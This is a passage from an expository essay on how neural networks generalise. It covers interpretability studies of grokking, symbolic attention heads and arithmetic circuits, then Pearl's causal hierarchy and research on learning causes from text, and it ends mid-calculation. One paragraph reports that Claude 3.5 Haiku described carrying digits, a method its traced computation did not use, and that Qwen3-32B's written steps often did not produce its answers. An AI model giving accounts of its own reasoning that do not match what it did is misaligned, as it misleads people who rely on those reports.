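Tests on longer inputs show how far a network can extend a rule, but not which procedure it uses. Researchers can investigate the procedure directly because they can read and change any number the network computes. They have worked out the complete procedures used by a few small networks and parts of those used by large language models.

### Addition on a circle

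The most complete account concerns modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. If the numbers run from 0 to 112, then 100 + 50 is 37, because 150 is 37 more than 113. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, or about 3,830, and tested it on the rest.

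The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on pairs it had not seen. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking, and Power and colleagues had first reported it in 2022.

Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the trained network adds. It turns each number $a$ into an angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ and $k$ is a whole number called a frequency. With $k = 1$, the numbers sit round a circle about 3.19° apart, like the hours on a clock with 113 hours. The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine, and its attention and feedforward layers combine them according to two identities from school trigonometry. If $\varphi$ is the angle of $a$ and $\psi$ is the angle of $b$, these are

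$$\cos(\varphi+\psi) = \cos\varphi\,\cos\psi - \sin\varphi\,\sin\psi,$$
$$\sin(\varphi+\psi) = \sin\varphi\,\cos\psi + \cos\varphi\,\sin\psi.$$

This adds the angles. In our example, 100 is at 318.6° and 50 is at 159.3°, which add up to 477.9°. That is a full turn plus 117.9°, the angle of 37, so the sum wraps round automatically.

To read off the answer, the last layer gives each candidate $c$ a score that is approximately

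$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c)),$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the weight of each frequency. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer. With $k=1$ alone, 38 would score 0.998, almost as much as 37. But the network uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and if they had equal weights, 37 would score 5 and 38 would score about −2.

Nanda and colleagues checked their account by removing parts of the network's internal activity, a method called ablation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss significantly, while keeping only those five lowered it by 70%, so the other activity had been slightly harmful. When they removed the sines and cosines of the five frequencies from the feedforward layer's output, the network did worse than if it had given all 113 answers the same probability.

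The network gets nearly all of the 8,939 pairs outside its training set right, although a lookup table of the training pairs would have no entries for them. It computes the angle of the sum as an intermediate step, using the same formula for every pair. This formula is a rule over variables, and the network learned it from training examples. At least one network fitted to statistical patterns can therefore do more than carry out a shallow correlational procedure.

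The rule developed gradually. Nanda and colleagues found that the circular method began to form after about 1,400 passes, long before the test score improved. From about 9,400 passes, the stored answers faded and the test score jumped. They attribute this to weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, because the circular method needs smaller weights than the stored answers do. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the network never grokked. With enough training data, performance on training and test pairs improved together, without the delay. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) proposes avoiding the delay by restricting the network's design so that it has less freedom to memorise.

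Still, the rule covers only 113 numbers. Each has its own input vector, so a number that never appeared in training would cause the same problem as the last digit in Marcus's experiment.

Later work found the same idea in other tasks. In modular multiplication, researchers had seen no similarly simple pattern and suspected a messier method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they had used the wrong mathematical tool, and that the network turns multiplication into addition. For example, if counting returns to 0 after 6, the first six powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Since 6 and 5 are the third and fifth powers, adding 3 and 5 shows that their product is the eighth power. The powers repeat every six steps, so the eighth power equals the second, which is 2. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer, because 30 is 2 more than 28, a multiple of 7. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic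 Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the trigonometric method even in a network that produces images of numbers.

Networks trained on the same task don't always learn the same method, though. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which different training settings produced different procedures for modular addition.

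### From words to variables

Language models contain a simple circuit for continuing repeated text that works on almost any word. Suppose a story mentions a Mr Vantongeren, and the tokeniser splits the name into "Vant" and "ongeren". When "Vant" appears again, the model should predict "ongeren", even if the name never occurred in training. At each position, one attention head records the previous token. A second head, called an induction head, attends to the position just after the earlier "Vant" and copies the token there.

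*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) summarises a study by Olsson and colleagues of 34 transformers. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads, which can copy whatever followed a token the last time it appeared, formed abruptly after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. At the same time, a measure of how much the models learned from their prompts rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats. Induction heads can't complete a pattern whose tokens are all new.

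Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied a task that requires abstract generalisation. The prompt gives examples such as "iac ilege iac" and "ptest yi ptest", followed by the incomplete sequence "ks ixe". The pattern is ABA, so the answer is "ks"; if the pattern were ABB, it would be "ixe". The tokens are random, so associations between them don't help. Marcus and colleagues used patterns like these in 1999 to argue that people process symbols.

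Llama-3.1 70B, an open model with 70 billion weights, was right 95% of the time after two examples. Yang and colleagues identified three groups of attention heads that do the work:

1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the tokens in each example and represent each token by its role, A or B.
2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads use the pattern of roles in the examples to predict which role comes next.
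3. In late layers, retrieval heads find the token that has this role in the unfinished example, and the model outputs it.

Yang and colleagues' main test was activation patching, which copies internal activity from one run of a network into another to see how the output changes. One run might contain "iac ilege iac" and another "ilege iac iac". Both end in "iac", but that final "iac" has role A in the first and role B in the second. If a head represented only the token, copying its output at that position would change nothing. When they copied the outputs of the symbol abstraction heads, the model's output shifted towards the answer the other rule would give, so these heads carry information about the token's role.

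They also tested whether the model needs these heads by disabling them. As they disabled more heads in any of the three groups, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they disabled other heads instead, they had to disable almost all of the model's heads to get the same result. Heads that scored highly as symbolic induction heads were mostly not ordinary induction heads, and the correlation between the two scores was only 0.11.

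Another test used a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to detect a property from a network's internal activity. Yang and colleagues trained one to tell ABA from ABB using one set of tokens, then tested it on entirely different tokens. The probe was right over 98% of the time. However, Kendiukhov explains that a property may be present in the activity without the network using it, and that a powerful probe may compute the property itself. The patching experiments are therefore better evidence here.

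Yang and colleagues tested 13 models from four families. They found all three groups of heads in the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models, but no robust evidence of symbol abstraction heads in the older GPT-2 models, which were also poor at the task. The same three stages appeared when Llama solved analogies between strings of letters and between words. But the word analogies relied on partly different heads, so the model doesn't seem to have a single circuit that handles every abstract pattern.

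The heads also keep some information about the particular tokens, so they may only approximate symbol processing. People's reasoning is not perfectly abstract either, since they often reason better about some subjects than others even when the logical form is the same. In terms of Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma, these models seem to implement a symbol system, at least roughly. Yang and colleagues think this supports the old view that abstract thought needs symbols, but counts against the claim that the machinery for symbols must be innate.

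### What makes the variables appear

Nobody designed these heads, so something in the training must favour them. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks on the ABA and ABB task, using different data for different networks. To detect symbolic roles, they took the average difference between a network's internal activity on the two rules and added it at the last token of the example. They then counted how often the network switched to the other rule's answer, which they call the flip rate.

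| What varied | Less diverse data | Flip rate | More diverse data | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct training examples | 200 | Near 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Size of vocabulary | 50 tokens | 0% | 500 tokens or more | Close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |

With only 200 examples, the networks also failed on new cases. But with 100 tokens and two rules, they got new cases right despite the low flip rate, so they had found another method that worked well enough. When Li and Webb trained these networks for much longer, the flip rate rose sharply, much as in grokking.

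Li and Webb also made some tokens appear only in role A and others only in role B. When every token had a fixed role, the networks could answer ordinary test questions by remembering which tokens belonged to which role. They then swapped the roles. Transformers with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed, while those with larger vocabularies still followed the rule. The failure resembles BERT's reliance on words such as "not". In this experiment, it happened when the shortcut worked throughout training and there were few enough tokens to make it easy to learn.

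A plain network without attention reached a flip rate of 100% in all five training runs, although it took about 40,000 training steps to master the task, compared with about 20,000 for the transformer. So the transformer's design made learning faster but wasn't necessary, which is evidence against the idea that only a special architecture can develop variables.

### Sums done by rough rules

Language models don't seem to do ordinary arithmetic in such an orderly way. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four pretrained models, including Llama3-8B, on short prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They used patching to find a part of Llama3-8B that accounts for 96% of its performance on such prompts. A few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the last position. Feedforward layers in the second half of the network then produce the answer,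 which requires only about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of these layers.

Many of these neurons respond to simple patterns. One is most active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. Others might respond when both numbers are odd, or when one of them is in a certain range. Such neurons could produce an exact answer in combination. Suppose one raises the scores of answers from 150 to 180, another raises those ending in 8, and a third raises those from 155 to 165. Only 158, the right answer, is raised by all three. Nikankin and colleagues classified 91% of the most important neurons as following rules of this sort, and called the method a "bag of heuristics".

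They conclude that the models neither memorise sums nor use a robust algorithm. This supports the earlier suggestion that training may produce only a patchwork of local rules. The circular method for modular addition is similar in that it also combines several signals, none of which is precise enough alone. It is still an algorithm, because a single formula generates all the signals and gives the right answer for every pair.

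What looks like a bag of heuristics could contain a similar formula, as happened with modular multiplication. Other researchers had found that language models given extra training in arithmetic contain regular waves like those in modular addition. Nikankin and colleagues accept that finding but think the waves are only part of a more complex mechanism.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku does addition. To add 36 and 59, the model uses two pathways at once. One estimates that the sum is around 92. The other computes the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer. The last-digit pathway is fairly abstract, because the model also uses it outside written sums, such as when working out the year a journal volume appeared.

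The method works if the estimate is off by less than 5. An estimate for two ten-digit numbers would have to be just as close, which is nearly as hard as doing the sum, so the method would not extend to long numbers. The model could still add them by writing out the steps. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude instead described the school method of carrying the 1. Barman and colleagues found a similar mismatch in Qwen3-32B, whose written steps often didn't lead to its answer. A model's explanation of how it reached an answer is therefore poor evidence of the procedure it used.

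### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that ordinary training may produce disorganised networks even when the output is perfect. They compared pairs of small networks that draw the same picture by computing a colour for each position. One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where people repeatedly chose the images they found interesting and the program varied the networks that produced them. The researchers trained the other network by gradient descent to copy the finished image.

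In one pair, both networks draw a skull. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network can open and close the mouth while the rest of the skull stays intact. Similar changes to the trained network distort the picture in ways that make no sense for a skull. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a "fractured entangled representation", because it splits up what belongs together and mixes what should be separate. They suggest that large models may have it too, and that it could limit their ability to generalise, create and keep learning.

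The comparison shows that two networks can produce the same output without representing its parts equally well. But the trained network had to reproduce only one picture, so its task didn't reward treating the mouth as a unit. If it had trained on thousands of skulls with open and closed mouths, a separate control for the mouth would have made the task easier. Li and Webb's results suggest that this kind of variety matters a great deal. The hypothesis is plausible for subjects on which a language model has little varied data, but there is much less reason to assume it for other subjects.

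### A board and a solar system

Researchers have also asked whether learning to predict sequences produces a world model, an internal representation of how a situation is arranged and how it changes. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer on the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs, and a disc changes colour when the opponent traps it in a line. The network learned to predict the next move from lists of moves, without being shown the board or the rules.

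Othello-GPT's top prediction was an illegal move only about 0.01% of the time. Another network, trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, still chose legal moves almost every time in games with that opening, so it wasn't recalling games it had seen.

Probes could read the state of each square from the first network's internal activity with an error rate of under 2%. To test whether the network used this information, the researchers changed the activity to represent one disc as the other colour. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no real game could reach that position. Later work found that much simpler probes could read the board if they classified discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white, another case in which the right description made a network look more orderly.

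*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 post on the Alignment Forum, describes neurons that work out the state of the board by applying local rules, each about a few squares and a recent move. So a network can represent the world fairly accurately and still compute that representation from many separate local rules.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) reached a more negative conclusion in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They trained a transformer on the positions of planets in simulated solar systems, and it predicted the orbits extremely accurately. They then gave it a little further training to predict the force on each planet. A network that had discovered Newton's law should have needed little help, because the law says that the force is proportional to

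$$\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. The researchers searched for a formula that matched the network's predictions, and found a strange one that bore no resemblance to Newton's law. When they repeated the procedure with a different sample of solar systems, they got a different formula.

This is good evidence that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee the deepest available explanation. It shouldn't surprise us, because one can predict an orbit without knowing about forces. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately nearly 80 years before Newton published his law of gravity. Newton's law also covers falling apples and tides, but the network had no data about either.

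Vafa and colleagues also tested networks trained on Othello and found that they tended to treat different boards as the same if the boards allowed the same next moves. The Othello and orbit results are therefore compatible, because in both cases the network learned the features of the world that helped with its predictions and was not guaranteed to learn the others. Theorems linking competent agents to world models give conditions under which such knowledge is unavoidable. The breadth of the training task therefore matters for AGI. Predicting everything that people write about physics demands more than predicting orbits, though even that need not produce one coherent law.

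### Classes of verbs or stored examples

Language offers another test, because a speaker has to learn which kinds of words go together. We expect a person or a group, such as "family", after "she gave the money to the", and a place, such as "airport", after "she walked to the". A learner could notice early that verbs of giving form one class and verbs of motion another, or it could store many sentences with each verb and generalise later by analogy between them. Psychologists have proposed both accounts of how children learn. Some, including Ben Ambridge, have suggested that language models show the second could work, since the models have enough weights to memorise a great deal.

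Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, tested this by following GPT-2 small through 450 saved stages of its training. At each stage, they compared the model's predictions after different verbs using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two distributions $A$ and $B$ with average $M$, this is

$$D_{JS}(A \,\|\, B) = \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(A \,\|\, M) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(B \,\|\, M).$$

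The difference between two verbs is zero if the model makes the same predictions after both. If the model learned by storing examples, its predictions after "give" and "sell" should diverge early, as it learns which nouns typically follow each verb, and the class they share should emerge later. If it learned classes first, "give" should differ from "walk" before it differs from "sell".

Differences between verb classes appeared before differences between individual verbs within a class, or at the same time. Verbs of giving and verbs of motion separated 50 training steps before differences appeared within either class. For two other classes, verbs like "meet" and verbs like "spray", both kinds of difference appeared together. Differences within classes then kept growing until the end of training. Jian and Manning also built a comparison model that simply counts which words occur with each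 verb. In that model, differences between individual verbs appeared first, and the classes became distinct only after much more data.

They found the same pattern in grammar. The model learned which verbs need an object, and how relative clauses work, for whole classes of verbs at once. But it learned relative clauses at different times for different classes, typically starting around step 950 for verbs like "meet" and around step 1,900 for verbs like "give".

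These results count against the simplest version of the stored-examples view. A more sophisticated version might survive, because counting neighbouring words is a crude way to use stored examples. It is also unclear how much abstraction the early classes involve. A network that has barely begun training can make only coarse distinctions, so we'd expect it to learn "a place comes next" before it learns which places go with "flee". Learning such a class is closer to Chollet's first kind of abstraction, based on similarity, than to learning a rule that holds whatever the content. Jian and Manning studied the behaviour of only one English model, not its internal representations.

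### From small networks to large ones

Most of the detailed findings come from small networks or simple tasks, and small networks don't always use the same procedure as large ones. Li and Webb's small transformers developed symbol abstraction heads like those in Llama, but not the other two groups of heads. Instead, they applied the rule by gradually rotating their internal vectors until the token with the right role was where the last layer could read it. Li and Webb suspect that the missing heads need a greater variety of rules to develop, but haven't tested this. GPT-2 lacks clear symbol abstraction heads, so a study of GPT-2 alone would have missed a mechanism that later models have.

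Large networks are also much harder to study. A single neuron often helps represent several unrelated concepts. Researchers try to separate these concepts with sparse autoencoders, extra networks that re-express the activity as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to understand one layer doing one task, and they note that larger models use more and bigger circuits. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its tracing methods gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts it had tried, and even then captured only part of the computation.

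How widely a finding applies depends on the claim it supports. One small network that adds by trigonometry disproves the claim that gradient descent can never find a general rule, but it gives little reason to expect that a commercial model uses such a rule for tax law or medical diagnosis. Likewise, a model that researchers found estimating 36 + 59 in a single pass may add correctly when it writes out the digits, because it can then read back its own steps and use a different procedure.

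## Whether knowledge of causes can be learned from text

A network can predict well and still be a bad guide to action. A network trained on weather records will learn to predict storms when the barometer falls, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause a storm. A system with human-level competence must be able to identify which regularities would hold under such interventions, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl argued for years that no amount of observation could supply that knowledge.

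### Seeing, doing and imagining

*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sorts questions into three levels, which Pearl elsewhere calls the ladder of causation.

| Level | Activity | Notation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Seeing | $P(y \mid x)$ | What does a symptom tell me about a disease? |
| Intervention | Doing | $P(y \mid do(x))$ | If I take aspirin, will my headache go away? |
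| Counterfactuals | Imagining | $P(y_x \mid x', y')$ | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? |

$do(x)$ means that somebody sets X to $x$, overriding whatever normally determines it. The third expression is the probability that Y would have been $y$ if X had been $x$, given that X was actually $x'$ and Y was $y'$.

Pearl holds that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. He placed nearly all machine learning on the first level, and in Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* he dismissed the achievements of deep learning as "just curve fitting". In his view, a better training objective wouldn't help, because a system that optimises any property of the observed data, "however noble or sophisticated", stays on the first level.

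### Three mechanisms with the same data

Suppose X is a fair coin, recorded as 0 or 1, and Y matches it 90% of the time. Both are 1 in 45% of trials, both are 0 in another 45%, and they differ in the remaining 10%. At least three mechanisms produce exactly these figures. Y might copy X with a 10% error rate, X might copy Y with the same error rate, or both might copy a hidden coin with an error rate of about 5.3% each, without affecting each other.

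| Mechanism | Chance that Y = 1 when we see X = 1 | Chance that Y = 1 when we set X to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Y causes X | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| A hidden coin causes both | 0.9 | 0.5 |

A network trained to predict such pairs cannot distinguish the three mechanisms, even if it is made larger or trained on a billion more pairs. The same predicted probabilities achieve the lowest possible loss, about 1.47 bits per pair, in all three cases.

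The compression argument doesn't help here either, because knowing which coin copies which doesn't make a description of the pairs any shorter. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) shows that in some families of systems with $n$ variables, a description of constant length can answer every question about observations, but answering every question about interventions takes a number of bits proportional to $n^2$. A system of 100 variables has 4,950 pairs of variables, so if each pair needed one bit, a learner could predict all the observations perfectly and still lack about 5,000 bits of causal knowledge.

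### The causal hierarchy theorem

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) turns Pearl's claim into a theorem and gives an example in which the observed data are misleading. In an imaginary population, a quarter of people are naturally resistant to a disease. A drug saves every resistant patient and kills every other patient. Doctors can't see who is resistant, but they mostly prescribe the drug to patients with high blood pressure, a symptom found in 95% of resistant people and nobody else.

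Hospital records then show that 74% of treated patients survive, compared with 32% of untreated ones. But only 25% would survive if officials gave the drug to everybody, and 40% would survive if they gave it to nobody. On the third level, about 2% of the untreated patients who died would have lived if they had taken the drug.

The theorem is about structural causal models, which have one equation for each observed variable and a probability distribution over unobserved background factors. To represent an intervention, we replace a variable's equation with a constant. For a given model, a higher level "collapses" to a lower one if every model that matches all its lower-level probabilities also matches all its higher-level ones. The theorem is that the set of models in which any collapse occurs has measure zero.

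Bareinboim and colleagues paraphrase this as saying that the levels "almost never" collapse. If we drew a model at random from any smooth distribution, the probability of drawing one with a collapse would be exactly zero, just as a dart thrown at a line has zero probability of hitting one particular point. Collapses are still possible, but only between the second and third levels. For example, if X is a coin toss and Y always copies X exactly, experiments can answer every counterfactual question. The first and second levels never collapse, because for every model, some other model fits the same observations but gives different results for at least one intervention. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, describe this as a way of stating that correlation never implies causation without assumptions.

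With assumptions, the situation changes, and Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading the theorem as a general impossibility result. Suppose we know that blood pressure is the only thing connecting the doctors' choices with the patients' resistance. We can then use a standard formula, in which $z$ stands for blood pressure:

$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\,P(z).$$

In the records, every treated patient with high blood pressure survives, as do about 1.6% of treated patients without it. High blood pressure affects 23.75% of the population, so the formula gives $0.2375 \times 1 + 0.7625 \times 0.0164 \approx 0.25$, which is the true survival rate if everybody takes the drug. The misleading records therefore give the right answer once we add one fact about how doctors prescribe. We could learn that fact from a sentence in a medical textbook, but not from the records.

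### What a corpus contains besides observations

Language models are trained on many such sentences. Suppose a corpus includes laboratory reports on our two coins, such as "we set X to 1 a hundred times, and Y came up 1 in 52 of them". If X caused Y, that number would usually be close to 90. The three mechanisms no longer all produce the same data, so a model can lower its loss by learning what happens when someone sets X. The theorem still holds for X and Y, but the model's data are the words people wrote after doing the experiment.

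Tiehen, in *Passing Pearl's Mini-Turing Test*, distinguishes causes from causal words. A system limited to the first level can't detect a cause, but it can detect the word "cause" as easily as the word "red". Tiehen therefore expects language models to pass Pearl's proposed test, in which a machine is given a simple story and must answer causal questions about it as well as a three-year-old can. He regards this as a fault in the test, because a model could pass while relying entirely on people who can act and imagine and have described the results.

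Pearl's position has changed. In *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research* (2021), he still maintained that learning should combine data with people's models of how the data arise. By September 2023 he had used ChatGPT. In an interview with his co-author Dana Mackenzie, *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (2023), he said he had been forced to reconsider his proof that observational studies can't answer causal questions. He explained that the restrictions of the ladder "do not hold anymore because the data is text", and text may contain information from the second and third levels.

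Judea Pearl tried ChatGPT on a puzzle from *The Book of Why*, which he and Dana Mackenzie published in 2018. A captain signals two soldiers to fire at a prisoner, and either shot is enough to kill him. The puzzle asks whether the prisoner would have survived if the first soldier had not fired. ChatGPT first said that shooting people is dangerous. After more prompting, it answered that the prisoner would still be dead, and correctly called this a case of overdetermination, in which an effect has more than one sufficient cause.

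Pearl added that ChatGPT has no causal model. He said that someone who asked about inoculations in a problem with the same structure would have to prompt it again from scratch, because "it won't generalize". The experiment can't establish this. It also isn't good evidence that ChatGPT can reason causally, because the puzzle comes from a popular book that ChatGPT may have trained on, and the best answer came after the conversation had stated that each soldier always fires on the signal. The prediction about inoculations is more useful, since anyone can test it on a current model.

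Some people reply to Pearl that a model doesn't need to represent causes to answer causal questions. A statistical formula can accurately predict basketball scores from players' heights without containing any concept of basketball. Similarly, a purely correlational model could learn when people reason about causes and what they conclude. This is a good reply to the claim that such a model can never produce a correct causal answer, but the model might still be imitating shallowly and fail on unfamiliar problems. If a model can apply a form of causal reasoning to any variables, however, it has an abstract rule in the sense that matters for AGI.

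### Causal parrots

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, think that language models only imitate causal knowledge shallowly. They accept that text offers a loophole in the theorem, which depends on one causal model being "meta" with respect to another. This means that observing the first is enough to answer questions about interventions in the second. For example, a scientist can discover from measurements that altitude affects temperature, but a reader can learn the same fact from a sentence in an encyclopedia.

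Zečević and colleagues then conjecture that a language model answers a causal question correctly only when the training data contained the fact and repeating it minimises the training error. A proof would require identifying the source of the causal facts in the training data and showing that repeating them minimises the training error. They call both steps infeasible or "at least fiendishly difficult". Their title states flatly that language models "are not causal", which is a stronger claim than a conjecture can support.

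Models were tested on whether they give correct causal answers. In one set of questions, the prompt stated a chain such as "A causes B" and "B causes C" and asked whether A causes C. Another set used chains of words, some about melting ice and rising seas and some about invented things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg.

| Model | Chains of letters (20 questions) | Chains of words (15 questions) | Invented words only (6 of the 15) |
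|---|---|---|---|
| OPT (Meta) | 20% | 27% | 0 |
| GPT-3 | 45% | 33% | 0 |
| Luminous (Aleph Alpha) | 50% | 47% | 3 |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 87% | 6 |

The three older models did badly, as we would expect from the conjecture. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got all 20 letter questions right. Two of the other models improved, but mostly by giving the same answer every time, and always saying yes would have scored 75%. GPT-4 needed no examples for the letter chains, but Zečević and colleagues suspect that it had trained on an earlier version of their questions.

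GPT-4's answers about invented words are harder to explain as recitation. No encyclopedia describes what a Quab causes, so GPT-4 must have applied a general pattern to unfamiliar terms. But six questions about the simplest kind of causal chain are very little evidence, and GPT-4 did as badly as its predecessors at reproducing known causal diagrams for particular subjects. More recent tests are inconclusive, and *The Causal Description Gap* describes language models' performance on recent causal benchmarks as uneven.

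Zečević and colleagues also suggest that understanding means learning from physical measurements, not reading about the result. By this standard, most people don't understand that smoking causes lung cancer, because they learned it from someone else. Pearl compares language models to pupils whose teachers had only learned from books, and he accepts that one can learn a lot about causes that way. He thinks people differ because they are born with a causal template that they update with new information. That might explain why people learn causes from less evidence, but it doesn't show that a network couldn't acquire a similar template from training.

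### Learning to experiment by imitation

A system that only repeated known causes would fall short of AGI, because people also find new ones. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines whether a system could learn to do experiments just by studying a record of experiments done by others.

They created small artificial worlds with five variables, A to E. In each episode, the variables influenced each other through a different pattern of links. An agent could first carry out five experiments, setting a variable to 4 or −4 and watching the others. It then had to make a given variable as high as possible. During training, however, the agent never acted and only learned to predict the moves of an expert, which set each variable in turn, worked out the links and chose the best action.

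D did not influence E, even indirectly, in any of the 1,277 patterns of links in the training data. In the test worlds, the main influence on E ran through D. The agent could now do its own experiments, and came close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's much better than they matched simpler strategies, such as repeating the action that had gone with the highest value of E or acting on the variable most correlated with E. When trained on worlds with linear effects and tested on nonlinear ones, it still got over 75% of the best possible reward.

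The agent did much worse when it could only watch the variables at test time, as we would expect from the causal hierarchy theorem. It also generalised less well with 428 patterns of links in its training data, and poorly with 195. Li and Webb found that variety in training has a similar effect on whether networks develop symbolic roles.

Lampinen and colleagues also found that explanations, like the laboratory reports about the two coins, can settle a question that the other data leave open. In one game, the object that earned a reward differed from the rest in colour, shape and texture at once, so the rewards did not show which property mattered. The researchers also trained some agents to predict explanations that mentioned shape, and others to predict explanations that mentioned texture. When the agents later had to choose among objects that each differed in only one property, the first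 group chose by shape and the second by texture.

The final experiment tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. In each game, an object's colour, shape or texture determined the reward, but the model wasn't told which. It could change one of these properties and see whether choosing that object earned a reward, and it then had to pick from a new set of objects. The prompt contained four example games in which only two of the three properties ever mattered. Chinchilla could still succeed when the third one mattered, as long as the examples included explanations or written reasoning. It also still did far better than chance when the final choice unexpectedly included a fourth object.

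These results refute the claim that passive training can never produce the ability to discover causes. They are much weaker evidence that language models can do science. The agents' worlds had five or ten variables and a short list of actions, and a designer wrote the expert's strategy. Chinchilla also needed good examples. The researchers chose its prompts from ten candidates by testing them on the two familiar properties, and the model did far worse on texture when the expert in the examples stopped experimenting as soon as it found the answer.

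Lampinen and colleagues argue, against Pearl, that data can be passive for the learner without being purely observational. Someone who reads a scientific paper still learns the results of an experiment, even though somebody else ran it. Much of the internet also consists of people describing what they tried and what happened, such as programmers explaining how they fixed a bug. Lampinen and colleagues don't claim that passive learning is as good as active learning.

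### What a competent agent must know

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) examines what an agent must have learned if it performs well. It proves that if an agent makes good decisions under a very wide range of distribution shifts, those decisions contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of its surroundings.

We can see why with the two coins. Suppose an agent bets on whether Y will be 0 or 1, and we tell it how we will interfere. We set X to 1, and then with probability $q$ we force Y to 0. The chance that Y comes up 1 is $(1-q)p$, where $p$ is the probability of Y being 1 when someone sets X to 1. A perfect agent bets on 1 as long as this chance is above ½. If X causes Y, then $p = 0.9$, and the agent switches its bet when $q$ reaches 4/9, or about 44%. If X doesn't cause Y, then $p = 0.5$, and the agent bets on 0 as soon as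 $q$ is above zero. We can therefore work out which mechanism the agent is relying on from the value of $q$ at which it switches.

The theorem needs strong assumptions. The agent has to do nearly as well as possible under every shift in a large family, which includes interventions on each variable and random mixtures of those interventions. It also has to know which shift has occurred. Its decision must not affect the variables that determine its reward, and no single decision can be best in every situation. Even then, the theorem covers only almost all environments, and we can recover only the part of the causal model that matters for the agent's reward. The reconstruction becomes less accurate as the agent's decisions get worse.

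*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) replaced the range of shifts with a range of goals. Suppose a lever sometimes opens a door. We let an agent choose between two goals for its next 100 pulls, either that the door opens at most 60 times or that it opens more than 60 times. We then repeat the offer with other thresholds. If the agent chooses "more than" for thresholds up to 69 and "at most" from 70, the door probably opens on about 70% of pulls. We can estimate this number from the agent's choices even if the agent has never stated it, and longer sequences of pulls make the estimate more precise.

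This theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can see its current state and eventually reach any state from any other, and that the rules never change. The agent must also be reasonably reliable at every goal up to a certain length. An agent that optimises only for its next step may have no world model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends this work to agents that can't see everything, and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) addresses the same question for decisions under uncertainty.

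Both sides of the dispute can use these results. If a language model ever acts well across a wide enough range of conditions, it must have learned more than which things go together, because its behaviour would contain a causal model however it was trained. Critics can reply that causal knowledge has turned out to be necessary, so a model that can't get it from text or from anywhere else will never be a general agent. The theorems don't establish which of these describes any actual system. No existing language model or person meets their conditions, since even people don't make nearly perfect decisions under every possible intervention. The theorems also concern what an observer could recover from an agent's choices, and don't require the kind of internal map that researchers looked for with probes.

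### Acting and learning from the results

A model that has only read about the world can make mistakes as soon as it acts in it. Suppose it trains on the notes of doctors who had seen X-rays that the notes don't include. In these notes, a prescription for antibiotics is good evidence that the patient has an infection. If the model writes the prescription itself, it may treat it as evidence, as if a doctor had written it, and conclude that the patient is infected. Lampinen and colleagues discuss work by Pedro Ortega and others, which found that in general a system can't learn to avoid this kind of error from an expert's demonstrations alone.

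Training on the results of its own actions corrects the mistake. Suppose Y causes X, and a model sets X to 1 itself. If it has learned only from observation, it gives a probability of 0.9 to Y being 1, although the true figure is 0.5. Its expected loss is

$$-\tfrac12 \log_2 0.9 - \tfrac12 \log_2 0.1 \approx 1.74 \text{ bits},$$

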